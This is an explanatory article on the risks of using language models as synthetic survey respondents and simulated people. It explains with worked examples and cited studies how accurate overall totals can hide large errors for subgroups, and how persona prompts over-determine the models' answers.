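# Risks of unnoticed subgroup errors when language models stand in for survey respondents or simulated people

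## How language models are made to answer and act as people

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. When a prompt contains a survey question and a description of a person, a likely continuation is an answer that such a person might give. Since about 2022, researchers have used this to produce survey data without interviewing people. A *synthetic respondent* is a language model that answers survey questions as if it were a person of a given description. The *persona prompt* is the part of the prompt that describes the person, usually by age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and similar attributes. Running the model with a few thousand different persona prompts produces a data file that looks much like one from an opinion poll.

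The same technique can drive characters in a simulated town, market or social network. Users of simulated respondents and characters include social scientists, market researchers, policy analysts and political campaign advisers. They usually check whether the synthetic answers match a real population overall, but a sample can pass that check and still misrepresent the answers of groups within the population.

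### From survey record to recorded answer

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) printed their full prompt template in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, so readers can easily follow one answer from start to finish. They took eight attributes (sex, age, education, employment status, occupation, income level, religion and ethnicity) from the record of each US respondent in the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes.

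Suppose a record describes a 47-year-old Hispanic Catholic woman with higher education, a part-time clerical job and a medium income. The prompt starts by telling the model that it is a survey respondent and should answer from this persona's point of view. Software then pastes each value from the record into a fixed sentence, such as "You are female" or "Your household income level is: medium", and omits the sentence if the value is missing. The next lines instruct the model to pick exactly one option and return only its number, without commentary. The prompt ends with the question, for example how interested she is in politics, followed by its numbered options and the word "Answer:".

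The model returns "2". A parsing program strips stray punctuation, matches the reply to an option by its number or wording, and stores the survey's code for that option. The team drew one reply per question at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Thirty-one questions and well over two thousand personas produced more than 70,000 persona-question pairs.

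Because the persona came from a real respondent's record, that person's recorded answer to the same question could serve as a *human benchmark*. The team also ran every question without the persona description. Comparing answers with this *no-persona baseline* shows whether and how the persona changed them. Persona prompting can be done without either safeguard. If an analyst makes up the personas or draws them from census tables, no individual's answers exist for comparison.

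### Three ways to read an answer

The "2" in the example is a *chosen option*, like the one answer a human respondent ticks for each question. To get a percentage for Hispanic women, an analyst counts the chosen options across all the personas of Hispanic women.

A language model writes its text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and then picks one. Software with access to these probabilities can ignore the pick and record the *option probabilities* instead. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, give the example of a question on the 2016 US presidential vote, where the software adds the probability of the token "Don" to those of other tokens that begin the answer "Donald Trump". However, some commercial interfaces reveal only the most probable tokens, twenty in OpenAI's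 case, so an unpopular option may have no recorded probability. The first token may also belong to a preamble like "My answer is" instead of an option.

The remaining format is a *stated distribution*, in which the model is prompted to give a percentage for every option. The prompt can be about one persona, a group such as Democrats, or a whole population.

For the invented respondent, the three formats might give the following (the numbers are made up):

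| Format | Request to the model | Very interested | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | Return one number | – | chosen | – | – |
| Option probabilities | Return one number; software reads the probabilities behind it | 3% | 94% | 2% | 1% |
| Stated distribution | Write a percentage for each option | 20% | 45% | 25% | 10% |

Some teams let the model write freely, then convert the text into a choice or a distribution. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for running questionnaires on language models, supports this method along with the three formats above.

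To get from individual personas to a group, the analyst averages. If *p*ᵢ(*k*) is the probability that persona *i* gives option *k*, the group's estimated share for *k* is the mean of *p*ᵢ(*k*) over its members. A chosen option simply counts as a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. The usual measure of error is then the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and the synthetic shares:

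TV = ½ Σₖ |human share of *k* − synthetic share of *k*|

The distance runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1. If a group's real answers split 20, 45, 25 and 10 percent across four options and every synthetic member picks the second option, the distance is 0.55.

The choice of format changes the results a good deal. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model a biased coin's exact probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities did not match the number in the prompt, although the model could state that number correctly and write out a sequence of 30 flips in roughly the right proportions. The same thing happened with opinions. When the team asked GPT-4 for the views of particular groups, its stated distributions were an average distance of 0.229 from the human ones, while its option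 probabilities were 0.550 away. The option probabilities were therefore less accurate than assuming that every option was equally popular, which gave a distance of 0.363.

Counting chosen options has a related weakness. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o to put the same question to the same persona 50 times. In 57% of the combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer every time. When they tallied the choices of 100 personas, the results were at a distance of 0.46 from those of a US opinion survey. A single request for the whole population's distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22. That request didn't use personas, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model is more accurate for any group within the population.

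Ahnert and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on four political surveys. They found that having the model choose an option best matched individuals' answers on most of the surveys. To match the spread of answers within a subgroup, they recommend having the model state a distribution, though the advantage varied by survey. Compared with the common method of reading the first token's probability, this reduced the distance between simulated and real distributions by about 0.22 on the 2017 German vote and 0.30 on the 2025 one. On the 2016 US vote, the reduction was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

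All these models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slower way of generating synthetic samples with GPT 5.4, and the samples from both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

A stated distribution gives a group's split on one question but contains no individual respondents. It cannot show whether the people who distrust banks are also the ones who skip elections, and it cannot provide individuals to act in a simulation. Projects that need separate individuals therefore still collect one answer at a time.

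### From silicon samples to digital twins and simulated agents

Lisa Argyle and five colleagues named the practice when they introduced "silicon samples" in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version February 2023). They used GPT-3, an early model that continued whatever text it received. They wrote short first-person backstories from the records of real participants in US surveys, ended each one just before the person would name a presidential candidate, and read the model's probabilities for the candidates' names. Across three elections, the simulated votes correlated with the reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94.

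Their larger idea was *algorithmic fidelity*. Critics had treated bias in a language model as one uniform slant. Argyle and colleagues argued that the bias is fine-grained and follows demographic lines, so that the right backstory can bring out the answers typical of a particular subgroup. They set four criteria for a model with this property:

- Readers cannot tell its answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the backstory from the answers.
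- The answers follow naturally from the backstory in content and tone.
- The relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data.

This was a claim about subgroups from the outset. A correct national total is weak evidence for it.

A demographic description leaves out nearly everything about a person, so some researchers give the model more information. A *digital twin* is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's record and earlier answers. The best-known examples come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (first released under another title). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American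 attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. For each participant, the team built several simulations that differed only in what the prompt contained, and counted how often each gave the same answer as the participant. The team has since rerun the work on Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the answers | Matches with the participant's answers |
|---|---|
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% |
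| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People are not perfectly consistent, so the last row is the sensible benchmark. The original version of the study became known for one such ratio, quoted in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a later simulation study of Canadian policy, as agents replicating people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. Dividing the figures in the table in the same way gives about 76% for a bare demographic persona and 75% for always naming the most common answer, which requires no model. The interviews do add information, but less than a reader might infer from the 85% figure alone. Park and colleagues also found that, in economic games played for real money, the richer prompts predicted people's choices no better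 than demographics did.

Other twins have done worse. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite a set of 19 preregistered studies in which the correlation between twins and their humans averaged only about 0.2. Part of the contrast comes from the measure, since counting exact matches rewards common answers. But Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, so differences in the questions and source material probably matter too.

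A *simulated agent* also has a persona, but unlike a synthetic respondent or a digital twin, which only answers a questionnaire, it acts repeatedly, usually among other agents. What it does at one step becomes part of the prompt at the next. The model for most later work is *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which placed 25 agents in a small virtual town called Smallville. Each agent kept a written memory of events, occasionally condensed it into more general conclusions (which the paper calls "reflection"), and used both to plan its day. The researchers watched the agents spread news, form acquaintances and organize a party, though seven of those invited did not turn up. They judged the agents by how believable their behavior was, and had no real town to compare it with.

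Researchers who already built computer models of societies saw a use for language models that act as people. In a traditional agent-based model, the programmer writes each agent's decision rule by hand, for example "buy if the price falls below ten". A language model can replace that rule and produce a decision from a persona and a situation. "Digital twin" is a better term for the interview-based simulations of 1,052 people, which answer questions separately and don't interact, though the literature sometimes also calls them "generative agents".

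### Uses and appeal

Market research is the clearest commercial use. Suchecki and Florès note that Esomar, an international association for the research industry, issued guidance in 2025 for buyers of synthetic data. They also describe a test that the consultancy PyMC Labs ran with Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The model wrote a free-text reaction to each product idea, and software turned the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The resulting product rankings reached about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. A company could reasonably use such rankings to drop the weakest of twenty ideas, but they do not show who would buy the products.

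Testing a questionnaire is a less demanding use of synthetic respondents. A survey team can try a draft on them to look for confusing wording or missing answer options, then correct it before surveying real people. Suchecki and Florès advise against digital twins but consider synthetic respondents suitable for this purpose.

For political campaigns, the main product on offer is the simulated focus group. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote guidelines on when a party could use one. Novelli ranks the options by how closely they resemble real voters. Digital twins are the closest but raise the most legal difficulties, and personas that a chatbot makes up on request are the least close. He prefers an option between the two, a synthetic population, which reproduces the statistical make-up of an electorate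 without copying any individual. These are recommendations and do not show what campaigns do.

Policy analysts use simulations to explore how people might react to a proposed measure. In *Conditional Endorsement*, simulated adults with different skills evaluated Canada's national AI strategy. The paper also lists earlier projects on universal basic income, in a society of more than 10,000 agents, and on ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy among agents with census-based profiles. In social science, Park and colleagues think simulation could help pilot experiments and estimate the effect of a sudden shock before data on it exist.

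Synthetic answers are attractive because they arrive in minutes and cost little. The model runs for *Out of One, Many* cost $29, $75 and $1,428. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 for the whole sample. This money must be spent before a digital twin can answer anything, so they recommend such twins mainly where many later studies can share them. Shorter interviews may lower the cost. The interview-based simulations matched 67.1% of answers when a random 80% of the transcript was removed, compared with 69.4% when they used the full transcript.

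Language models can also stand in for people who are hard or expensive to survey because they are few, live far away, speak another language or do not respond to pollsters. A persona prompt for a member of such a group takes no longer to write than any other, and a researcher can run a thousand of them. For a small charity or a student without a fieldwork budget, the realistic alternative may be no data on the group at all. Synthetic answers are attractive here because human answers are scarce, but that scarcity also leaves researchers little to check them against.

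## What subgroup miscalibration is, and how a correct total can hide it

*Subgroup miscalibration* is a gap between the answers a model produces for a subgroup and the answers its members give, regardless of how accurate the model is overall. A *subgroup* is any set of people in the population who share one or more attributes, such as Black adults or retired Catholics.

### Group errors and the total

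For a yes-or-no question, the error for group *g* is a simple subtraction:

*e*ᵍ = *s*ᵍ − *h*ᵍ

Here *s*ᵍ is the percentage of the group's synthetic members who answer yes, and *h*ᵍ is the percentage of its real members who do. A positive error means that the model overstates support. Suppose the groups do not overlap, together make up the whole population, and appear in the synthetic sample in the right proportions. The error in the overall result is then the sum of the group errors, each multiplied by the group's share of the population, *w*ᵍ:

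*E* = Σ *w*ᵍ *e*ᵍ

Errors of opposite sign cancel in this sum. In the following made-up example, a pollster asks three groups whether they support a new measure.

| Group | Share of population | Real support | Synthetic support | Error (points) | Effect on the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 52% | +2 | +1.4 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 45% | −15 | −3.0 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 46% | +16 | +1.6 |
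| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The synthetic survey matches the national result exactly, but its breakdown by group is wrong. It shows no majority for the measure in B, where 60% of people actually support it. Real support is 30 points lower in C, at 30%, yet in the synthetic data C comes out one point ahead of B.

The total looks fine partly because errors cancel and partly because C is only a tenth of the population. An error of 16 points in C moves the national figure by 1.6 points, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Even if the model made no errors in other groups to offset the one in C, it could be wrong about C by 30 points and the total would still be within that margin.

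The match also depends on the groups' shares of the population. If the same model is used in a region where A, B and C make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the people, real support is 42% but the synthetic figure is 47.6%. A model that passed a national check can therefore fail in a city or a customer base with a different make-up, even though its answers for each group haven't changed. In the same way, the error for B may itself be an average of opposite errors for its men and women.

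Real errors seldom cancel this neatly, but they do have opposite signs. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared the answers of 1,500 US adults with synthetic answers based on the same people's attributes. It was written for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. The best of the OpenAI models tested produced a synthetic sample in which 60% disapproved of President Trump's performance, against 55% of the real sample. The model overstated disapproval by 15 points among Black adults (85% against 70%) and understated it by 20 points in the "other race" category (40% against 60%). Chance may account for some of the 20-point gap, since a group that makes up 5% of such a sample has only 75 members and a margin of error of about 11 points.

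Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, also found that the Pew Research Center's digital twins of its survey panelists estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

### Wrong levels and wrong differences

An error in a group's level of support is separate from an error in the difference between two groups, which is *e*ᵍ − *e*ʰ, one group's error minus the other's. If a model overstates support by 12 points in both groups, both levels are wrong but the difference between them is right.

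*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reanalyzed data in which something close to this happened. Participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, had rated the Democratic Party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Three language models, all from 2023 or earlier, had generated the same ratings for synthetic respondents. The last column below is the difference between the first and third.

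| Source of the ratings | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 73.4 | 42.2 | 21.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.3 | 58.7 | 19.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 56.6 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.1 | 39.3 | 24.7 | 30.4 |

GPT-4 rated the party 11 to 14 points too warmly for all three groups, but it got the gap between Democrats and Republicans right to within a point. Its ratings would have been good enough for an analyst interested only in party differences, but not for one who wanted to know how Independents felt. Falcon-40B's ratings were too cold for Democrats and slightly too warm for Republicans, so it understated the gap by about 20 points, while GPT-3.5 overstated it by about 20.

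The overall distribution of answers can also look right while the differences between groups are badly wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey. When the prompt asked for a probability for every option, the overall synthetic and human distributions were nearly the same. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.011 to 0.023, where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum. But the models' answers depended far too much on group membership. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, and up to about 67% of it in the synthetic answers.

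Sometimes, though, the total and the subgroups are both accurate. Tigre and Souto also examined digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had said whether they would buy various grocery products at given prices. The twins' answers were yes 43.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the people. Within every age, race and income group, differences among the twins' answers corresponded well to differences among the people's, with slopes between 0.80 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. The twins were based on many of each person's earlier answers, and the same twins did much worse on tests of reasoning errors. Whether an accurate total is a reliable sign of accurate subgroups thus depends on the task as well as the model.

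### Questions with several options

When a question has more than two answer options, there is no single error to subtract, so researchers use the total variation distance. For example, *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) computes it once for the whole sample and again for each subgroup. A question from Morris's survey shows the calculation. It asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes.

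| Answer | Real respondents | Synthetic respondents | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rules | 28% | 59% | 31 |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% | 2 |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% | 29 |

The differences add up to 62 points. Each misplaced answer counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it has been added, so the distance is half of that, 31 points or 0.31. This means 31% of the synthetic answers would have to move to another option to match the human ones. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the absolute value of the error.

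The missing sign makes the distance useful for detecting subgroup errors, as long as the analyst computes it in the right order. The distance for the whole population, *D*, can never exceed the weighted average of the group distances, *D*ᵍ:

*D* ≤ Σ *w*ᵍ *D*ᵍ

Errors in different groups can cancel when researchers pool everyone's answers before measuring the distance, but not when they measure each group separately and then average the distances. In the three-group example, the pooled distance is 0, but the average of the group distances, weighted by group size, is 6 points. A plain average gives 11 points because it counts the two small groups as much as the large one. An "average subgroup error" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they weighted the groups.

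The distance ignores the order of the options, so moving a person from "strongly approve" to "somewhat approve" counts as much as moving them to "strongly disapprove". For rating scales, it helps to report the group averages too.

### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

*Individual accuracy* is how often a model gives the same answer as the particular person it imitates. It can be low even when the group's total is correct. If a group is evenly split between yes and no, and the model picks either answer with equal probability for each member, it will be wrong about half of them but about right on the group's total. Individual accuracy can also be high when the total is wrong. If 90% of a group says yes and the model says yes for everybody, it matches 90% of the individuals but overstates support by 10 points. High individual accuracy may also take no special skill. On the General Social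 Survey, the best result Chen and colleagues got from a language model matched about 59% of answers, as did a *demographic lookup*, a simple predictor that returns the most common answer among real people with the same attributes.

In machine learning, *calibration* usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Subgroup miscalibration is an error in the predicted shares of answers within a group, and it can occur even when a model is well calibrated in the machine-learning sense. For example, a model that gives every person in the three-group example a 50% chance of supporting the measure has perfectly calibrated confidence, because half the population does support it. But its errors for groups A, B and C are 0, −10 and +20 points.

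*Lost within-group variety* means that a subgroup's synthetic members agree with each other more than its real members do. On a 0-to-10 scale, half of a real group might answer 2 and the other half 8, while all of its synthetic members answer 5. The averages match, but the real group's disagreement is gone. Comparing averages would miss this error, but the total variation distance would catch it, since no synthetic answer matches a real one. On a yes-or-no question, a group cannot lose variety without its percentage also changing. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents in Pew's tests tended to make some answers nearly universal and also exaggerated the differences between groups, a separate problem that can occur alongside lost variety.

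### The wrong people or the wrong answers

A synthetic sample can also go wrong before the model answers anything, if the set of personas has the wrong demographic mix. Tigre and Souto call this "wrong WHO" and distinguish it from "wrong WHAT", where the personas have the right attributes and the model gives the wrong answers for them. If *v*ᵍ is a group's share of the synthetic sample and *w*ᵍ its share of the real population, one way to write the split is:

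*E* = Σ (*v*ᵍ − *w*ᵍ) *s*ᵍ + Σ *w*ᵍ (*s*ᵍ − *h*ᵍ)

The first sum is the error from the mix and the second is the error from the answers. *Reweighting*, the standard correction for an unbalanced survey, counts members of underrepresented groups more heavily and members of overrepresented groups less. This makes *v*ᵍ equal to *w*ᵍ, so the first sum becomes zero. The second sum does not contain *v*ᵍ, so reweighting does not change it.

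Suppose the persona pool in the three-group example contained 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. The synthetic total would be 49.4%, and reweighting would raise it to 50%, exactly the real figure. Support in B would still be 15 points too low and support in C 16 points too high, because reweighting changes only how much each group's answers count in the total. An analyst who saw the total match could wrongly conclude that the sample was sound.

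Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measured the mix problem on its own. They sorted one million Korean personas published by NVIDIA into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, then compared the cells' shares with official statistics using the total variation distance. The share of any subgroup made up of those cells can be off by at most this distance.

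The personas' distance from the April 2026 population register was 1.81 points, which Song and Hong equate to the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people. People aged 70 and over were the most underrepresented, making up 15.2% of the personas and 16.3% of the register. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was only 0.56 points, equivalent to a survey of about 30,000 people. The personas were the same in both comparisons, but the population had aged between 2024 and 2026, and the two sources count different people (the register includes Koreans living abroad). Researchers who claim that a persona set "matches the census" should therefore specify which census they used.

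Adjusting the personas to the register's separate totals for sex, age and province cut the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Adjusting each of the 204 cells individually cut it to zero, by construction. These errors are small and easy to repair, but they involve three attributes that official statistics cover well. The same personas were less accurate on other attributes. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) found that they matched official totals for single attributes but not for three combinations of attributes, including university major with occupation. A pool can have the right number of engineering graduates and the right number of nurses but far too many nurses with engineering degrees.

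None of these figures involve a survey answer. Song and Hong point out that the 1.81 points would limit the error in an opinion estimate only if real and synthetic people in the same cell answered alike, and Song and Hong did not test this. The feeling-thermometer data suggest this assumption can fail badly. The synthetic respondents in that data had the same demographic profiles as the real participants, and Tigre and Souto attribute about 97% of Falcon-40B's error to wrong answers.

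### Why ordinary checks miss it

The simplest reason subgroup errors go unnoticed is that many validations check only the total, or one summary number that behaves like a total. *Out of One, Many* reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and reported votes, but Tigre and Souto note that the correlation among political Independents in the 2020 data was about 0.02. Independents were too few, or had too little effect on the overall pattern, to pull down the overall correlation. Even a correlation calculated across subgroups can mislead, because it can be high when the groups are in the right order but the estimates for them are wrong. Morris's best model had a correlation of 0.93 with the real results by subgroup, yet was wrong by 8 points on average for the groups he examined.

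An accurate total is also weak evidence that a model has connected the right answers with the right people. Wang and colleagues gave eleven open-weight models some of each person's earlier answers along with a demographic profile. Adding the profile improved the population estimates, and most of this improvement remained when the profile came from an unrelated census record or an invented persona. But comparisons between groups improved only when the profile belonged to the actual respondent. A researcher who looked only at the population estimates would hardly have noticed that the profiles described the wrong people.

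Some validations compare groups to check whether the synthetic data reproduce known differences. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can pass this check by *label-following*, which means basing its group differences more on the demographic label in the prompt than on the individual's other answers.

The choice of test questions adds to the problem. Researchers need human answers for comparison, so they tend to use well-known surveys whose results have been online for years. Those results may be in a model's training data, in which case the test partly measures memorization. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues used only the 2016–2024 rounds of the General Social Survey, which they describe as a partial remedy. Memorization may well improve accuracy more for the total than for the groups, since news reports repeat a national percentage far more often than its breakdown by religion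 or income.

Success on a familiar question can give false confidence about others. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) found that synthetic samples came within 1 point of real voting intentions for Congress but missed attitudes to undocumented immigrants by 11.3 points. The setup that did best on voting intentions did worst on Trump's approval rating. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. Each persona included the person's 2024 vote. Even so, GPT-5.2's overall percentages were wrong by an average of 14.5 points across 52 single-answer questions, compared with about 4 points on Trump's approval in their first report. The new questions differed in subject as well as familiarity, and the errors were largest on health care, so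 memory cannot explain the whole increase. Whatever the cause, a test on popular political questions is weak evidence of how a model will do on anything else.

The clearest case is the zoning question, which concerned a proposal that became prominent after the model's training data ended. The synthetic sample reversed the public's preference, which Morris could see because he had also asked 1,500 people. A company or ministry generally uses synthetic respondents for a new question because nobody has asked people yet, so it has no human benchmark for the total, let alone for each group.

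### How many people a check needs

Even when a human benchmark exists, it often contains too few members of a small group to reveal an error. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage in a random sample of *n* people is at most

*m* = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

The 0.25 applies to an evenly split group, which needs the largest sample. Setting *m* to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives 384.2, so a margin of 5 points requires about 385 people in the group. If the group is a tenth of the population, a random sample needs about 3,850 people to include that many of its members.

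| Margin of error | People needed in the group | Random sample if the group is 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 10,680 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 3,850 |
| ±10 points | 97 | 970 |

Suppose a researcher checks the three-group example against a random survey of 400 people. The survey's total has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the synthetic total matches it exactly. Group C has only around 40 members in the survey, so its margin is about 15 points. The model's 16-point error there is only just distinguishable from chance, and a 10-point error would not be. Comparing two groups takes even more people, about 770 in each for a margin of 5 points on the difference between them.

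Real surveys usually need more people than these minimums, because weighting the answers to match the population makes the estimates less precise. In a survey of language-model users by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research center at Elon University, a question that went to 261 people had a margin of error of 7.0 points, compared with 6.1 from the formula above. The difference comes from the survey's "design effect" of 1.33, which means it needs 1.33 times as many people to reach a given precision. With that design effect, the required sample rises from 385 people to about 510.

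Few surveys are large enough. A June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) had 3,488 respondents and an overall margin of error of 1.8 points, but a group that makes up a tenth of a sample that size has about 350 members, slightly short of 385. Pew recruited extra Asian adults to get more precise results for that group, then weighted their responses to match their true share of the population. This is much cheaper than enlarging the whole sample, but it works only for groups that the survey's designers chose in advance.

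Narrower groups soon become too small to check. The US data that Taday Morocho and colleagues used cover well over two thousand people, but only 14 Hindus and 4 farm owners. The largest changes from adding a persona tended to occur in small groups like these. Chance fluctuations are also largest in small groups, so with 14 people it is very hard to tell the two apart. Small samples also inflate the total variation distance. If 100 real people answer a question with four equally popular options, even a perfect model will show a distance of about 7 points on average by chance. A researcher who knows this may reasonably attribute a larger gap to noise too, and will sometimes be wrong.

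Generating more synthetic respondents does not help, because there are too few real ones. Ten thousand synthetic members of group C would give a very precise estimate of the model's answer, 46%, but that answer would still be 16 points too high. Real respondents are hard to recruit. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview, so a new random sample of 3,850 would require contacting about 190,000 to 770,000 people.

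## Why a persona prompt produces the typical answer

People who fit the same description still disagree. Two 47-year-old women in the same Polish town, with the same schooling and income, may differ on immigration because of a neighbor, a job or a parent that no persona prompt includes. Synthetic respondents with the same profile differ much less. Their answers depend mostly on the attributes in the prompt, and they tend to give the answer the model treats as typical for that kind of person.

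Language models learn to predict text, and one that did so perfectly would give each answer about as often as real people who fit the persona do. If 60% of those people favor a policy, about 60 runs in 100 should favor it. Researchers instead find *over-determination*, where the persona predicts the synthetic answer more strongly than the same attributes predict real people's answers.

### How strongly the persona determines the answer

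To measure this, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. The persona prompt listed 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values, such as how much the person cares about following traditions. Two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 questions about topics such as trust, immigration, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. The real participants had answered the same questions, but the prompts did not include their answers.

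For each question, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the answer from the 31 attributes, once for the real people and once for each model. They tested it on respondents they had left out of the fitting. The result, *R*², is the share of the variation in answers that the attributes account for. Because the models' answers were less spread out overall than people's, the researchers also put the results on a common scale:

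explained variation = *R*² × (variance of synthetic answers / variance of human answers)

On this scale, a value of 1 represents all the variation in real people's answers to a question. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, so its rows do not divide exactly into one another.

| Measure | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
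| Variation it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Persona's share of the source's own variation (*R*²) | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective dimensions (out of 15) | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The persona accounts for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. This is a separate problem from lost variety. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona alone produced more variation among the synthetic respondents (1.22 for both models) than real people showed in total.

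Careless answers and changes of mind make real people harder to predict, but this noise cannot plausibly explain the gap between them and GPT-5-mini. To do so, it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers to a typical question.

The "typical answer" in the table is the regression's estimate, from the human data, of what people with a given profile say on average. Both models' answers followed this estimate more closely than real people's answers did. They matched the individual much less well, correlating at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answers. A regression that used the same attributes correlated at 0.44, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

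The models produce their own version of the typical answer, which can be wrong. On an average question, the mean synthetic answer was 0.44 (Gemini) or 0.50 (GPT-5-mini) human standard deviations away from the mean human answer. Gemini's uncorrected answers were slightly further from the typical human answer than real people's answers were, and GPT-5-mini's were only slightly closer. Both models' answers were clearly closer only after the researchers subtracted the average shift on each question. Making that correction when estimating a subgroup's opinion requires human answers to the same question.

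The last row of the table describes how answers to different questions go together. From the correlations among the 15 questions, the researchers calculated

effective dimensions = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern in the answers. The result would be 15 if the questions were unrelated and 1 if all the answers rose and fell together. Real people's answers spread over nearly ten dimensions and the models' over about five. A synthetic respondent's views on trust therefore reveal more about its views on immigration than a real person's would.

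Chen and colleagues found over-determination in other data too. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% of the variation in the synthetic answers. Personas also had too much influence on synthetic answers to the World Values Survey.

In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models tend to keep one viewpoint whatever the demographic features in the prompt. The European data suggest that when a model has a strong default answer, the persona can have too little effect on one question and far too much on another. When asked about their interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's synthetic respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's answered "Quite interested", compared with 33% of real people. With most synthetic respondents giving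 the same answer, the persona explained less variation than it does among people (0.10 and 0.05, against 0.21).

### Asking again and withholding attributes

Asking each persona the same questions several times and keeping the variation did little to make synthetic respondents more individual when Suchecki and Florès tested it with GPT-5-mini. They put all 15 questions to 1,000 personas three times, and in 58% of cases all three answers were identical. The variation between runs came to 0.098 on the human scale, or 12% of the variation that the persona leaves unexplained among real people. It is also the wrong kind of variation, because it comes from random draws, whereas a real person's unusual opinion usually has a history and affects their other opinions.

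The researchers also found that both models relied heavily on attributes that resembled the question, a pattern they call "semantic anchoring". When the question was whether government should reduce income differences, the person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in real people's. Country was the best predictor for real people, at 36%. The prompt's layout may have strengthened the anchoring, since values such as equal treatment always came directly before the question.

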